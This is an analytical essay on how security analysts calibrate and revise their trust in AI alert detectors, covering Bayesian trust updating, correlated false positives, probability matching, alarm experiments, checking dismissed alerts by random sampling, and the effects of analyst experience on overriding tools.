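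Researchers have seldom measured this. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production use. Even a field study that reports how many alerts a system removed may not describe what was in them. A SOC could start by recording whether an analyst opened each alert before closing it. Otherwise, no one can tell from its records whether the analyst investigated and disagreed with the detector or never looked.

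## How reliance changes after analysts see the model err

Analysts see a detector's mistakes when they open its alerts, and each mistake is evidence about how far to trust it. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were less willing to use a model after watching it err, even when it outperformed them. But losing some confidence after an error is rational, so we need to know how much loss is justified before calling anyone's reaction excessive.

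### How much five false alerts should matter

Suppose an analyst expects 80% of a detector's alerts to be real, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if she had seen ten alerts, eight of them real. Statisticians write her belief as Beta(8, 2), a probability distribution over the detector's true precision with an average of 8/(8 + 2). After each new alert, she adds 1 to the first number if the alert was real, or to the second if it was false.

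| What she has seen | Belief | Expected precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | Beta(8, 2) | 80% |
| One false alert | Beta(8, 3) | 73% |
| Five false alerts | Beta(8, 7) | 53% |
| Five false alerts, then ten real ones | Beta(18, 7) | 72% |
| Five false alerts, then twenty real ones | Beta(28, 7) | 80% |

An analyst who needs twenty good alerts to regain the trust she lost over five bad ones may be responding rationally. A detector with 80% precision produces four real alerts for every false one, so it takes twenty real alerts to offset five false ones. If her estimate of the detector's precision had been as firm as 100 past alerts would justify, the five false alerts would have lowered it only to 76%, but she would still need twenty real ones to return to 80%.

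The order of the alerts doesn't affect this calculation. An analyst who trusts a detector less because its mistakes came first departs from the benchmark, unless the detector may have changed in the meantime. She has reason to discount old successes if the detector has drifted, or old failures if the vendor has fixed it. If she halves the weight of all her past evidence after a fix, Beta(8, 7) becomes Beta(4, 3.5), and ten real alerts bring her estimate back to 80%.

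Many detectors have much lower precision, and for them a real alert should change an analyst's trust more than a false one. Suppose she expects 24% precision and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed alerts. One false alert lowers her estimate only to 22%, while one real alert raises it to 31%. Five false alerts lower it to 16%, but two real ones then bring it back above 24%. So she should lose trust in such a detector slowly and regain it quickly. Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly makes sense only for a detector that is usually right.

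The analyst still has reason to open alerts, because at 53% an alert is about a thousand times more likely to be real than the 0.05% threshold requires. Starting from Beta(8, 2), she would have to see nearly 16,000 false alerts in a row before her estimate fell to the threshold, and long before then she should suspect that something had broken.

### Two hundred alerts from one mistake

The calculation assumes that each alert is separate evidence, but that assumption can easily fail when a model is faulty. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026), a notice to companies that manage computers for others, describes an example. After Apple updated its Mac operating system to macOS Tahoe 26.6 on July 27, 2026, SentinelOne's Static AI engine began flagging ordinary parts of the system as malware, including the login window and the App Store. SentinelOne confirmed the error.

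Suppose an analyst at a company with 200 Macs receives one such alert from each. If she starts from Beta(8, 2), her estimate of the detector's precision falls to 4% if she counts 200 separate failures, but only to 73% if she counts one. She would do better to keep two estimates, one for alerts about those system files on updated Macs, which are almost certainly false, and one for SentinelOne's other alerts, which are about as reliable as they were the week before. If she ignored every SentinelOne alert from a Mac, she would also miss real malware.

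Analysts need to interpret a fix as carefully as the error itself. SonicWall's *Capture Client*, a support page for customers who use SentinelOne's software, describes a fix in two stages, first a global list of files to exclude and later a new version of the program. The exclusion list stops the known false alerts, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better at recognizing harmless files. The new version may be better at this, so analysts have reason to discount the old failures once they are using it.

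Sometimes the model isn't at fault. SentinelOne's customers also received false alerts that February. The company's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) traced them to another firm's reputation feed, which had misclassified a file. An analyst who trusted the learned model less after that incident would be blaming it for the feed's error.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

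Even people with an accurate idea of an alarm's precision may not act on it sensibly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. About 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

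When people can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching their response rate to the share of true alarms makes them less accurate than always choosing the response that is right more often. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time, about 56% from answering true alarms and 6% from ignoring false ones.

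| Alarms that are true | Best fixed response | Correct with the fixed response | Correct with matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Ignore all | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | Answer all | 75% | 62.5% |

The table counts both kinds of mistake equally. When their costs differ, matching can be much worse. If an analyst opens a share *r* of alerts at random, her average cost per alert is *rc* + (1 − *r*)*pL*, where *p*, *c* and *L* are again the probability of an attack, the cost of an investigation and the loss from a missed attack. This is a straight line in *r*, so the cheapest choice is always to open all alerts or none. With the usual $50 investigation and $100,000 loss, and a 1% chance that an alert is real, the average cost per alert is $50 if she opens them all and $1,000 if she opens none. If she opens 1% of them to match their precision, it is $990.50, barely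 less than if she ignored them all.

Opening only some alerts is sensible if the analyst can pick out the more suspicious ones, or if she doesn't have time for all of them. But she shouldn't choose what share to open just because it matches the share of alerts that are real.

People seem to match without thinking it through. In the experiments described in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, people playing for money matched even when there was no pattern to exploit, and many rated the fixed strategy as better once someone described it to them. So simply showing analysts the calculation may help.

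### What happens when people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. A red light warned when a container seemed to hold a faulty product, and the participant decided whether to have the product reworked. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Participants practiced with feedback and then learned the alarm's exact record, including its precision.

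In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. Right and wrong answers carried equal points, so people whose alarms were mostly false did best by ignoring them all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A group average can therefore look like probability matching even when many members use a fixed strategy.

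In the second experiment, participants could look at the container's data, which took about eight seconds away from an arithmetic task. With this option, they almost never ignored alarms. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, they checked most of them, and their final decisions about alarms were 98% correct.

Participants checked more alarms than the experiment's scoring justified. Checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being true earned only 0.4 points on average, while eight seconds of arithmetic earned about 1.2 points at the pace people managed in the first experiment. But a missed attack usually costs a company far more than an unnecessary investigation, so the same caution would make sense for an analyst.

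Giving people another task to do at the same time changed their behavior, while making each check almost twice as long barely did. When 90% of alarms were false and people had three tasks instead of two, they ignored most of the alarms again, and three of the twelve ignored more than 90%. This group knew as much about the alarm's precision as the people who had kept checking, and differed only in how busy they were.

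Analysts can check alerts, so their situation is more like the later experiments than the first. If they start closing alerts unread, a manager should check how much the queue has grown before concluding that they have stopped trusting the detector. But the participants were students who spent less than an hour with an invented alarm, and analysts with years of experience using a noisy detector may behave differently.

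### Many false alarms and very rare attacks

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used a task much closer to an analyst's. They recruited people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly through computing email lists and security courses, and analyzed the results of 51. Each played a junior analyst who judged "impossible travel" alarms, which are triggered when one account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. A guide explained how to recognize innocent causes, such as a VPN that disguises a user's location.

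Each participant judged 50 alarms. In one group, 25 were false (50%), and in the other, 43 were false (86%). Layman and Roden call these percentages false alarm rates.

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of true alarms escalated | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Total time | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

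The group with more false alarms took 40% longer and had much lower precision, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the share of true alarms they detected. Each participant in the group with more false alarms had only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with fewer false alarms detected a larger share on average, 78% against 69%, but its median was not higher.

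The lower base rate of true alarms could account for nearly all of the drop in precision, so the drop doesn't show that false alarms damaged anyone's judgment. Someone who escalates 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% if half of the alarms were true, but 39% if only seven in 50 were. The second group's precision was close to that, with an average of 42% and a median of 33%. The average share of correct decisions was almost identical in the two groups, at 75% and 76%.

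The extra time is harder to explain without distrust, but false alarms may simply take longer to judge. If a false alarm took about 24 seconds and a true one about eight, the different mix of true and false alarms would account for the whole gap. One participant in the second group recalled escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", whereas a cry-wolf effect would have led them to dismiss such alarms.

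In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, when there were only three. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", meaning that people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as software removes more of them.

Layman and Roden suggest that detection suffers only when true alarms are very rare. That would reconcile the two studies, since 14% of alarms were true even in Layman and Roden's harder condition. The tasks also differed. Layman and Roden's participants only had to review alarms, while Sawyer and Hancock's were processing email and had to notice the attacks along the way. An analyst whose detector has a precision of 1% works with true alarms as rare as the attacks in Sawyer and Hancock's study but, like Layman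 and Roden's participants, knows that a detector has already flagged every item.

Some decline at low base rates could come from sound reasoning about probability. Suppose an email contains clues that are 20 times as common in attacks as in ordinary email. If 20% of emails are attacks, this one is 83% likely to be an attack. If 1% are, it is 17% likely. Someone who reports only emails that are probably attacks would report it in the first case and let it through in the second. Her estimates would be right, but she would be wrong to require that an attack be more likely than not, because 17% is far above any sensible threshold for taking a closer look.

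People may also keep habits they learned at one base rate after the rate changes. In an experiment summarized by Layman and Roden, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms that were true 52% of the time and another on alarms that were true 12% of the time, then tested both on alarms that were true 32% of the time. The group trained at 12% caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than the group trained at 52%. Analysts who have spent a year with a poor detector might therefore need practice on real attacks when they get a better one, in addition to being told that it is better.

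### Early mistakes and lasting overrides

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with analysts' reactions to a model's errors, but it is hard to interpret. Participants sorted a stream of alerts with an AI tool that recommended a priority and severity for each. Some of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

Some participants accepted more of the tool's advice and decided faster as the session went on. Others, who had received misleading advice early, kept verifying its recommendations and often overrode them, even after its accuracy improved. Both habits tended to last once formed. Participants accepted confident statements more readily than hedged ones, and those who already doubted the tool took its cautious phrasing as confirmation that it was unreliable.

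If early errors have this effect, a SOC that switches on a new detector before tuning it could suffer for months. But the paper gives no sample size, and some participants weren't professional analysts. It also says all participants saw the same alerts in the same order and the same tool behavior. If so, everyone received the early misleading advice, and it isn't clear who makes up the comparison group.

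The skeptical participants may have been the ones who noticed the early errors. If so, they may already have been more careful or skilled than the others, and would have overridden the tool more often regardless of when it erred. To test whether early errors themselves cause skepticism, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same errors either early or late.

We also can't tell whether the lasting overrides were a mistake. An analyst who started with a Beta(8, 2) prior on the model's accuracy, which has a mean of 80%, should lower that estimate to 67% after two early errors, and would need to see eight correct recommendations to return to 80%. Resistance would be reasonable after three correct recommendations but hard to defend after fifty. The paper doesn't report how many correct recommendations followed the errors, or how often the overrides were right. Malamas and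 Koutras say that both heavy reliance and lasting skepticism can be rational responses to working under strain.

### Three patterns of trust

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people, with an average age of 22.6, to rate their trust in a detector after each of 100 trials. In each trial, participants steered a drifting circle with a joystick while looking for a person in a set of drone photos. The detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" before each set, and participants could accept the announcement or switch screens and check the photos themselves. They learned whether the detector had been right before they rated their trust.

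Chung and Yang fitted each person's ratings with a version of the Beta calculation:

trust = (α₀ + *n*ₛ*w*ₛ) / (α₀ + *n*ₛ*w*ₛ + β₀ + *n*ᶠ*w*ᶠ)

Here α₀ and β₀ describe the person's initial opinion, *n*ₛ and *n*ᶠ count the detector's successes and failures, and *w*ₛ and *w*ᶠ are the weights the person gives each. In the earlier example, α₀ is 8, β₀ is 2 and both weights are 1. The ratings fell into three groups.

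| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a failure | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Sets of photos they checked | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Steering score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |

Most people gave successes and failures about equal weight, as the benchmark requires. The label "Bayesian" means only that their ratings moved smoothly, as the formula predicts. The ratings may still have been inaccurate. The oscillators' trust swung too widely for the formula to describe it well.

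The disbelievers gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success. With their average weights, their trust in a detector that is right 66 times out of 100 would fall from about 18% to 15% over the session. They also had lower expectations of automation before the experiment began, so their disbelief didn't come only from the detector's mistakes.

The disbelievers still paid attention to the detector's warnings. They checked more photos and detected threats about as well as everyone else, but their steering suffered because they spent so much time on the other screen. An analyst with the same attitude would investigate every alert thoroughly and fall behind on her other work, but that is much safer than closing alerts unread.

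A single trust rating may hide different levels of trust in a detector's warnings and its all-clears. Chung and Yang gave different participants detectors that were right between 62% and 70% of the time, and the mix of the three groups didn't differ significantly between detectors. Those accuracy figures combine warnings with all-clears. Only 8 of the worst detector's 44 warnings were correct (18%), compared with 40 of 60 for the best (67%). But the worst detector's all-clears were right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the best. Someone could sensibly distrust the worst detector's warnings and trust its all-clears. Manzey and colleagues found that people do make this distinction. False alarms mainly affected how their participants responded to alarms, and misses mainly affected how they responded when there was no alarm.

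### The feedback trap

Chung and Yang's participants learned the correct answer after every set of photos, including those they hadn't checked. Real analysts rarely get this feedback, so Layman and Roden gave their participants none during the main task. An analyst who closes an alert unread usually learns that it was real only if the intrusion is discovered some other way.

Analysts who close alerts unread won't see when the detector improves. Suppose a SOC's records show that 0.02% of a certain kind of alert are real. That is below the 0.05% threshold, so the analysts sensibly decide to close these alerts unread. Then the vendor retrains the model, and 10% of the alerts are now real. The analysts keep closing them because nothing in the queue looks different, and each one they close costs the company $10,000 on average.

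The analysts in this example acted rationally. They formed an accurate opinion and acted on it, but the policy they chose then kept them from seeing the evidence that would have corrected it. Too much trust is easier to correct, because an analyst who expects too much of a detector opens its alerts, finds that many are false and lowers her estimate.

The trap gets worse if the SOC's software records every closed alert as a false positive. Suppose the analyst who has reached Beta(8, 7), an estimate of 53%, closes the next 100 alerts unread. She has learned nothing, so her estimate should stay at 53%, but an estimate based on the software's records will fall to Beta(8, 107), or 7%. The SOC should leave unread alerts out of any calculation of precision.

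### Checking dismissed alerts at random

Analysts can estimate how many dismissed alerts are real by investigating a small random sample of them. Software should choose the sample, because analysts who pick the alerts that look most suspicious will overestimate the number, and those who pick the alerts that are quickest to resolve will probably underestimate it. Whoever investigates a sampled alert should do so thoroughly, ideally without knowing that a colleague dismissed it.

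The number of checks needed depends on how much the detector has improved. If a share *p* of dismissed alerts are now real, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many checks, at $50 each, give a 95% chance of finding at least one real attack.

| Dismissed alerts that are now real | Checks needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 11 | $550 |
| 10% | 29 | $1,450 |
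| 1% | 299 | $14,950 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | $299,500 |

Most SOCs lack the resources to prove that dismissals are safe, but they can find out with little effort when a detector has become much better. A SOC could run 30 checks in the week after each major update and a few every week in between, which would reveal a large improvement quickly and a small one eventually.

The SOC also has to give the new evidence enough weight. Suppose it has investigated 200 alerts of some kind and found two real attacks, a precision of 1%. After a model update, it checks 50 dismissed alerts and finds five real attacks. Pooling all 250 alerts gives an estimated precision of 2.8%. If the SOC believes the update changed the model substantially and counts the old record as only 20 alerts, the estimate is 7.4%, which is closer to the 10% in the new sample. A SOC that always gives old and new alerts equal weight will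 be slow to notice that its detector has changed.

The SOC can check some kinds of alerts more often than others, as long as it knows each alert's chance of selection. It might check one in five dismissed alerts from important servers and one in fifty from laptops. If it finds two real attacks on servers and one on a laptop, it should count each server attack as five and the laptop attack as fifty, and estimate that about 60 of the dismissed alerts were real. With only three discoveries, this estimate is very rough. If one faulty machine has produced a thousand identical alerts, sampling machines makes more sense than sampling alerts.

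Showing analysts the results may not be enough to change their habits. The disbelievers in Chung and Yang's study saw the detector's successes and failures 100 times, but their trust stayed low. So a SOC should decide beforehand what to do when a check finds a real attack. For example, it could immediately return that kind of alert to the investigation queue, even if no one's opinion of the detector has changed.

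## How experience changes reliance

An experienced analyst is better able than a novice to notice when a detector is wrong. She may also be more likely to reject it when it is right, because she trusts her own judgment more. So we can't tell from seniority alone whether an analyst's skepticism is accurate.

Research outside security supports both effects. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* describes an experiment in which novices used a machine-learning tool to find earlier inventions relevant to a patent. Only those who could draw on patent examiners' knowledge made good use of the tool's advice. As evidence for the other effect, the paper cites Logg and colleagues, who found that US national-security professionals gave little weight to advice and made worse forecasts as a result. Those professionals discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms,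 so a senior analyst who overrules a model may be treating it as she treats her colleagues.

### Four kinds of experience

"Experience" can mean years in the job, general knowledge of security, knowledge of a particular network, or time spent with a particular detector. Suppose a company hires an analyst who has worked in security for 15 years. She knows a lot about attacks, but on her first day she doesn't know when the company runs its backups or which harmless files its detector tends to flag. A colleague who has worked in the job for only two years, all at this company, knows both. If they disagree about an alert, the new hire is probably the better judge of whether a tool belongs to an attacker, but her colleague can probably tell more reliably whether the detector is making one of its usual mistakes.

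Senior people are also beginners on equipment they haven't used. A red teamer with over ten years' experience told Thurner and colleagues about receiving a log from an unfamiliar Cisco wireless controller and giving a language model the device's documentation to make sense of it. The red teamer's experience provided little basis for overriding the model on that log.

### An experiment with IT support workers

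Allen and Choudhury studied an experiment at an Indian technology company with more than 100,000 employees. Its support staff resolve "help tickets", such as requests to reset a password or fix a security problem, usually by finding the right runbook (step-by-step instructions) among more than 7,000 and following it. A new tool compared each ticket's text with past tickets and listed the most likely runbooks. The worker picked one and checked details such as the server's address, and the tool then carried out the steps. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the company didn't tell participants this.

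The 153 participants, all volunteers, each had four hours to resolve eight tickets. Most resolved four by hand and slightly changed versions of the same four with the tool. Allen and Choudhury measured experience as years of IT work, which ranged from none to 15 and averaged six. The average participant had been at the company for only about two years, and everyone had an hour's training on the tool. The results therefore concern years of IT work rather than familiarity with the tool.

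Overall, participants resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, which isn't a significant difference. Results differed greatly between groups. The last column of the table leaves out any ticket that the participant had already tried using the other method.

| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved | Effect on first attempts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | −21 points | −29 points |
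| 4–6 | +16 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| 7–9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| 10 or more | −5 points (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |

Allen and Choudhury argue that ability grows quickly in the first years and then levels off, while aversion to the tool's advice keeps growing, so the tool's benefit should rise with experience and then fall. They regard the first-attempt results as confirmation. Those results do show the loss among the least experienced and the gain at seven to nine years, but the gain at four to six years disappears.

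Participants rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of the tickets they handled with the tool, and a wrong one on 3.6%, so about four in five of their rejections were mistakes. They could sometimes tell good suggestions from bad, since they rejected 37% of the wrong ones and only 16% of the right ones. Most of their rejections were still mistakes because the tool was right so often. They chose the correct runbook for 80% of tickets, and would have reached 90% by always taking the top suggestion.

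Both the least and the most experienced workers rejected a lot of correct advice, mostly by setting the ticket aside for someone to resolve by hand later. The least experienced set aside tickets that took their colleagues nine minutes longer, on average, than the ones they attempted, so they seem to have given up on hard problems. The most experienced set aside tickets that were no slower to resolve than the rest. In interviews, junior workers said they didn't know enough to judge the suggestions. Senior workers said they would be responsible if a runbook damaged connected systems. One with 12 years' experience said "we cannot go blindly".

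These explanations are less secure than the main result. Nobody can randomly assign experience, and Allen and Choudhury call their analysis of the reasons exploratory. Senior and junior staff also worked on different sets of tickets, although the same rise and fall appeared among mid-level staff, who all drew from one set.

The senior workers' caution may also have been rational. In the experiment, a ticket counted as unresolved if someone set it aside, but in normal work a person would resolve it by hand. Suppose manual work costs an extra $25 and the tool's suggestion has a 10% chance of being wrong. Manual work is then worthwhile if running the wrong runbook would do more than $250 of damage on average. Taking down a key server could easily cost more than that. The experiment didn't measure such damage, so its results can't show whether the senior workers were too cautious or the junior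 ones not cautious enough.

### How close IT support is to alert triage

As in a SOC, staff work through a queue, follow written procedures, pass harder cases to senior colleagues, and decide whether to accept the software's suggestions.

But accepting the tool's suggestion immediately changed a live system, which opening an alert does not do. The senior workers' reluctance is more like an analyst's reluctance to let software disconnect a server. In triage, a sense of responsibility might instead make analysts more willing to open doubtful alerts, because they will have to answer for missed intrusions.

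The tool was also right far more often than many detectors are. If the same workers rejected 37% of false alerts and 16% of real ones from a detector with 24% precision, about 88% of their overrides would be right, compared with 20% in the experiment. Yet they would be no better at telling good advice from bad, and would still dismiss about one real attack in six. So a senior analyst's high rate of correct overrides may be due to the detector's low precision, not necessarily the analyst's skill.

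Finally, an IT worker usually finds out when a fix has failed, because the person who asked for help complains. An analyst may never learn that she dismissed a real attack. After 15 years of triage, she may therefore have learned less about a detector's errors than an IT worker learns about runbooks in the same time.

### Feeling like an expert

People's confidence can grow even when their ability doesn't. Hood (2023) deliberately created this situation in experiments reported in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. Hood recruited 103 people for one experiment and 157 for another through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at fake film posters, received advice from an AI agent, and decided whether to produce each film. They earned slightly more if their decisions matched majority opinion.

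A random half of the participants received tips that helped them pass a quiz, while the rest received useless ones. In the first experiment, people with the useful tips rated their expertise at 5.1 out of 7 on average, and the others rated theirs 1.6. The self-described non-experts accepted more of the agent's advice when the format of the advice changed between practice and the real task, for example from "likely" to "75-percent probability". The change made little difference to the self-described experts.

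The effect depended on an unfamiliar format, so it doesn't show that non-experts always defer to AI. It does suggest that a new dashboard might make inexperienced analysts more compliant for a while. The experiments can't show whether deferring was a mistake, because the only "right" answer was the majority's opinion.

Hood also asked 75 professional imagery analysts to count four-door sedans in blurry satellite photographs, and 47 of them, with about eight years' experience on average, finished. Those who saw the output of six models, with statistics for choosing the best one, made fewer errors than those who saw only the AI agent's count (3.9 on average, compared with 6.1). They didn't follow the agent's advice more closely, though, and doing so wouldn't have helped much, because Hood had generated the advice at random around the correct count. The detailed output may have made people work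 harder, but it didn't help them recognize good advice.

The monograph says the professionals engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated output, but the evidence is contradictory. Hood's statistical analysis links the detailed output to less dislike of the agent, while his conclusion says it increased dislike. A second experiment, in which 124 business analysts and editors counted errors in written passages, supports the claim better. Of those who could choose a format, 68% chose the simpler one. Neither experiment included novices, so we can't tell whether they would have been keener on the detail.

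### Knowing the network

*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) compared how people with and without security knowledge used a simplified intrusion-detection system. Participants judged whether individual network events were malicious and whether a sequence of events amounted to an attack. Those who knew more about security recognized more of the malicious events and mislabeled fewer benign ones.

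General knowledge of security wasn't enough for the overall decision. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarizes Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's study as finding that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did. The evidence for this is less direct, because the study compared people who differed in their knowledge of security. It also tested how well people judge events, not whether they accept a model's judgment.

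The finding fits what practitioners say about models. Another red teamer told Thurner and colleagues that a language model without added context "does not know in which environment the alarm occurred", although the environment can determine whether the alarm is false. An analyst who overrides a model because the flagged server sends payroll files every Friday has a much better reason than one who says she has seen hundreds of alerts like it. A colleague can also check the first reason, and the SOC can write it down or give it to the model. Once the model has that information, the analyst should stop discounting its verdicts for lacking it.

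### Juniors and seniors in security

No published study seems to have compared how often junior and senior analysts are right when they override the same detector. The closest evidence is from Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, in which analysts with no more than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others. He suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on emails that users report. If so, recent practice at the task helped more than years in the job.

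Bono's figures on overrides don't separate junior from senior analysts, and the trial was too small to compare them reliably. Fifty-six analysts saw the agent's verdicts, and each saw one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. If half of the analysts had been senior, even a 25-point difference between the groups in catching that email could have been due to chance.

Other studies don't compare novices with experienced analysts. Ndichu and colleagues summarize an earlier trial by Microsoft of its own Security Copilot, in which 149 novices worked 26% faster and 7% more accurately with the tool, but the trial had no experienced group. They also describe 45 analysts at one SOC who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. Only some of the analysts kept using it, and Ndichu and colleagues don't say whether those were the junior ones. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned but not run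 a study that would include both graduate students and practitioners.

In interviews, trust in automation did not simply fall with experience. Thurner and colleagues interviewed an analyst with over 20 years' experience who favored letting language models respond to incidents automatically, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another analyst, with at least 11 years' experience, considered such automation too risky. An engineer with at most two years' experience warned against running a model's scripts in a customer's systems without understanding them.

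Language models may also change how juniors gain experience. One engineer, whose SOC has a searchable knowledge base built on a language model, was pleased that juniors could ask the tool and free senior staff for more important work. The risk is that juniors will hear less about the network's undocumented quirks. But *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people doing security tasks with a language model, found that those who started with the model did better on later tasks without it. Some participants also abandoned correct answers when the model was confidently wrong, and others ignored correct advice that sounded hesitant.

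*AI Knows Best?* (2025) directly compared novices and experts making tutoring decisions with advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Novices followed the advice more often and were more accurate overall, even though they accepted more of its mistakes. Experts more often rejected advice that was correct. Novices could have been more accurate without being better judges of the advice, because following a source that is right 80% of the time is a good policy even for someone who can't evaluate it. But treating every alert from a detector with 24% precision as a real attack would be wrong about three times in four.

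### Better founded or only stronger

Suppose one junior and two senior analysts separately judge the same 1,000 alerts, of which 240 are real attacks. Both seniors dismiss more false alerts than the junior does. The first does so because she knows the network well. The second is no better than the junior at telling real alerts from false ones, but demands more evidence before believing any alert. The figures are invented, and the bottom row uses a standard bell-curve model of such judgments.

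| Analyst | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed | Share of dismissals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior | 380 (50%) | 24 (10%) | 94% |
| Senior with better-founded skepticism | 608 (80%) | 24 (10%) | 96% |
| Senior with merely stronger skepticism | 608 (80%) | 79 (33%) | 88% |

The analyst who is merely more skeptical dismisses 55 more attacks than the junior. A manager who looked only at the share of correct dismissals could miss this problem, because all three analysts are right in most of their dismissals. If this analyst closes alerts without opening them, at the usual $50 per investigation and $100,000 per missed attack, the extra dismissals save about $14,000 and cost $5.5 million.

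A SOC can't tell from its ordinary records which kind of senior it has, because juniors and seniors see different alerts. If the junior in the table passed on every alert she didn't dismiss, 36% of the alerts reaching her senior colleagues would be real, compared with 24% of those reaching her. Her lower opinion of the detector and their higher one would both be accurate for the alerts they each see.

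The SOC could find out by adapting the earlier test for bias against models. Juniors and seniors would judge the same old alerts, and the SOC would compare how often each group dismisses the real ones and the false ones. About 50 judgments of real attacks from each group, such as ten analysts judging five attacks each, would probably be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 33%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would take about 700 from each group. The SOC should also record how long each analyst has worked with that network and that detector, because it could otherwise mistake the effect of local knowledge for the effect of seniority.
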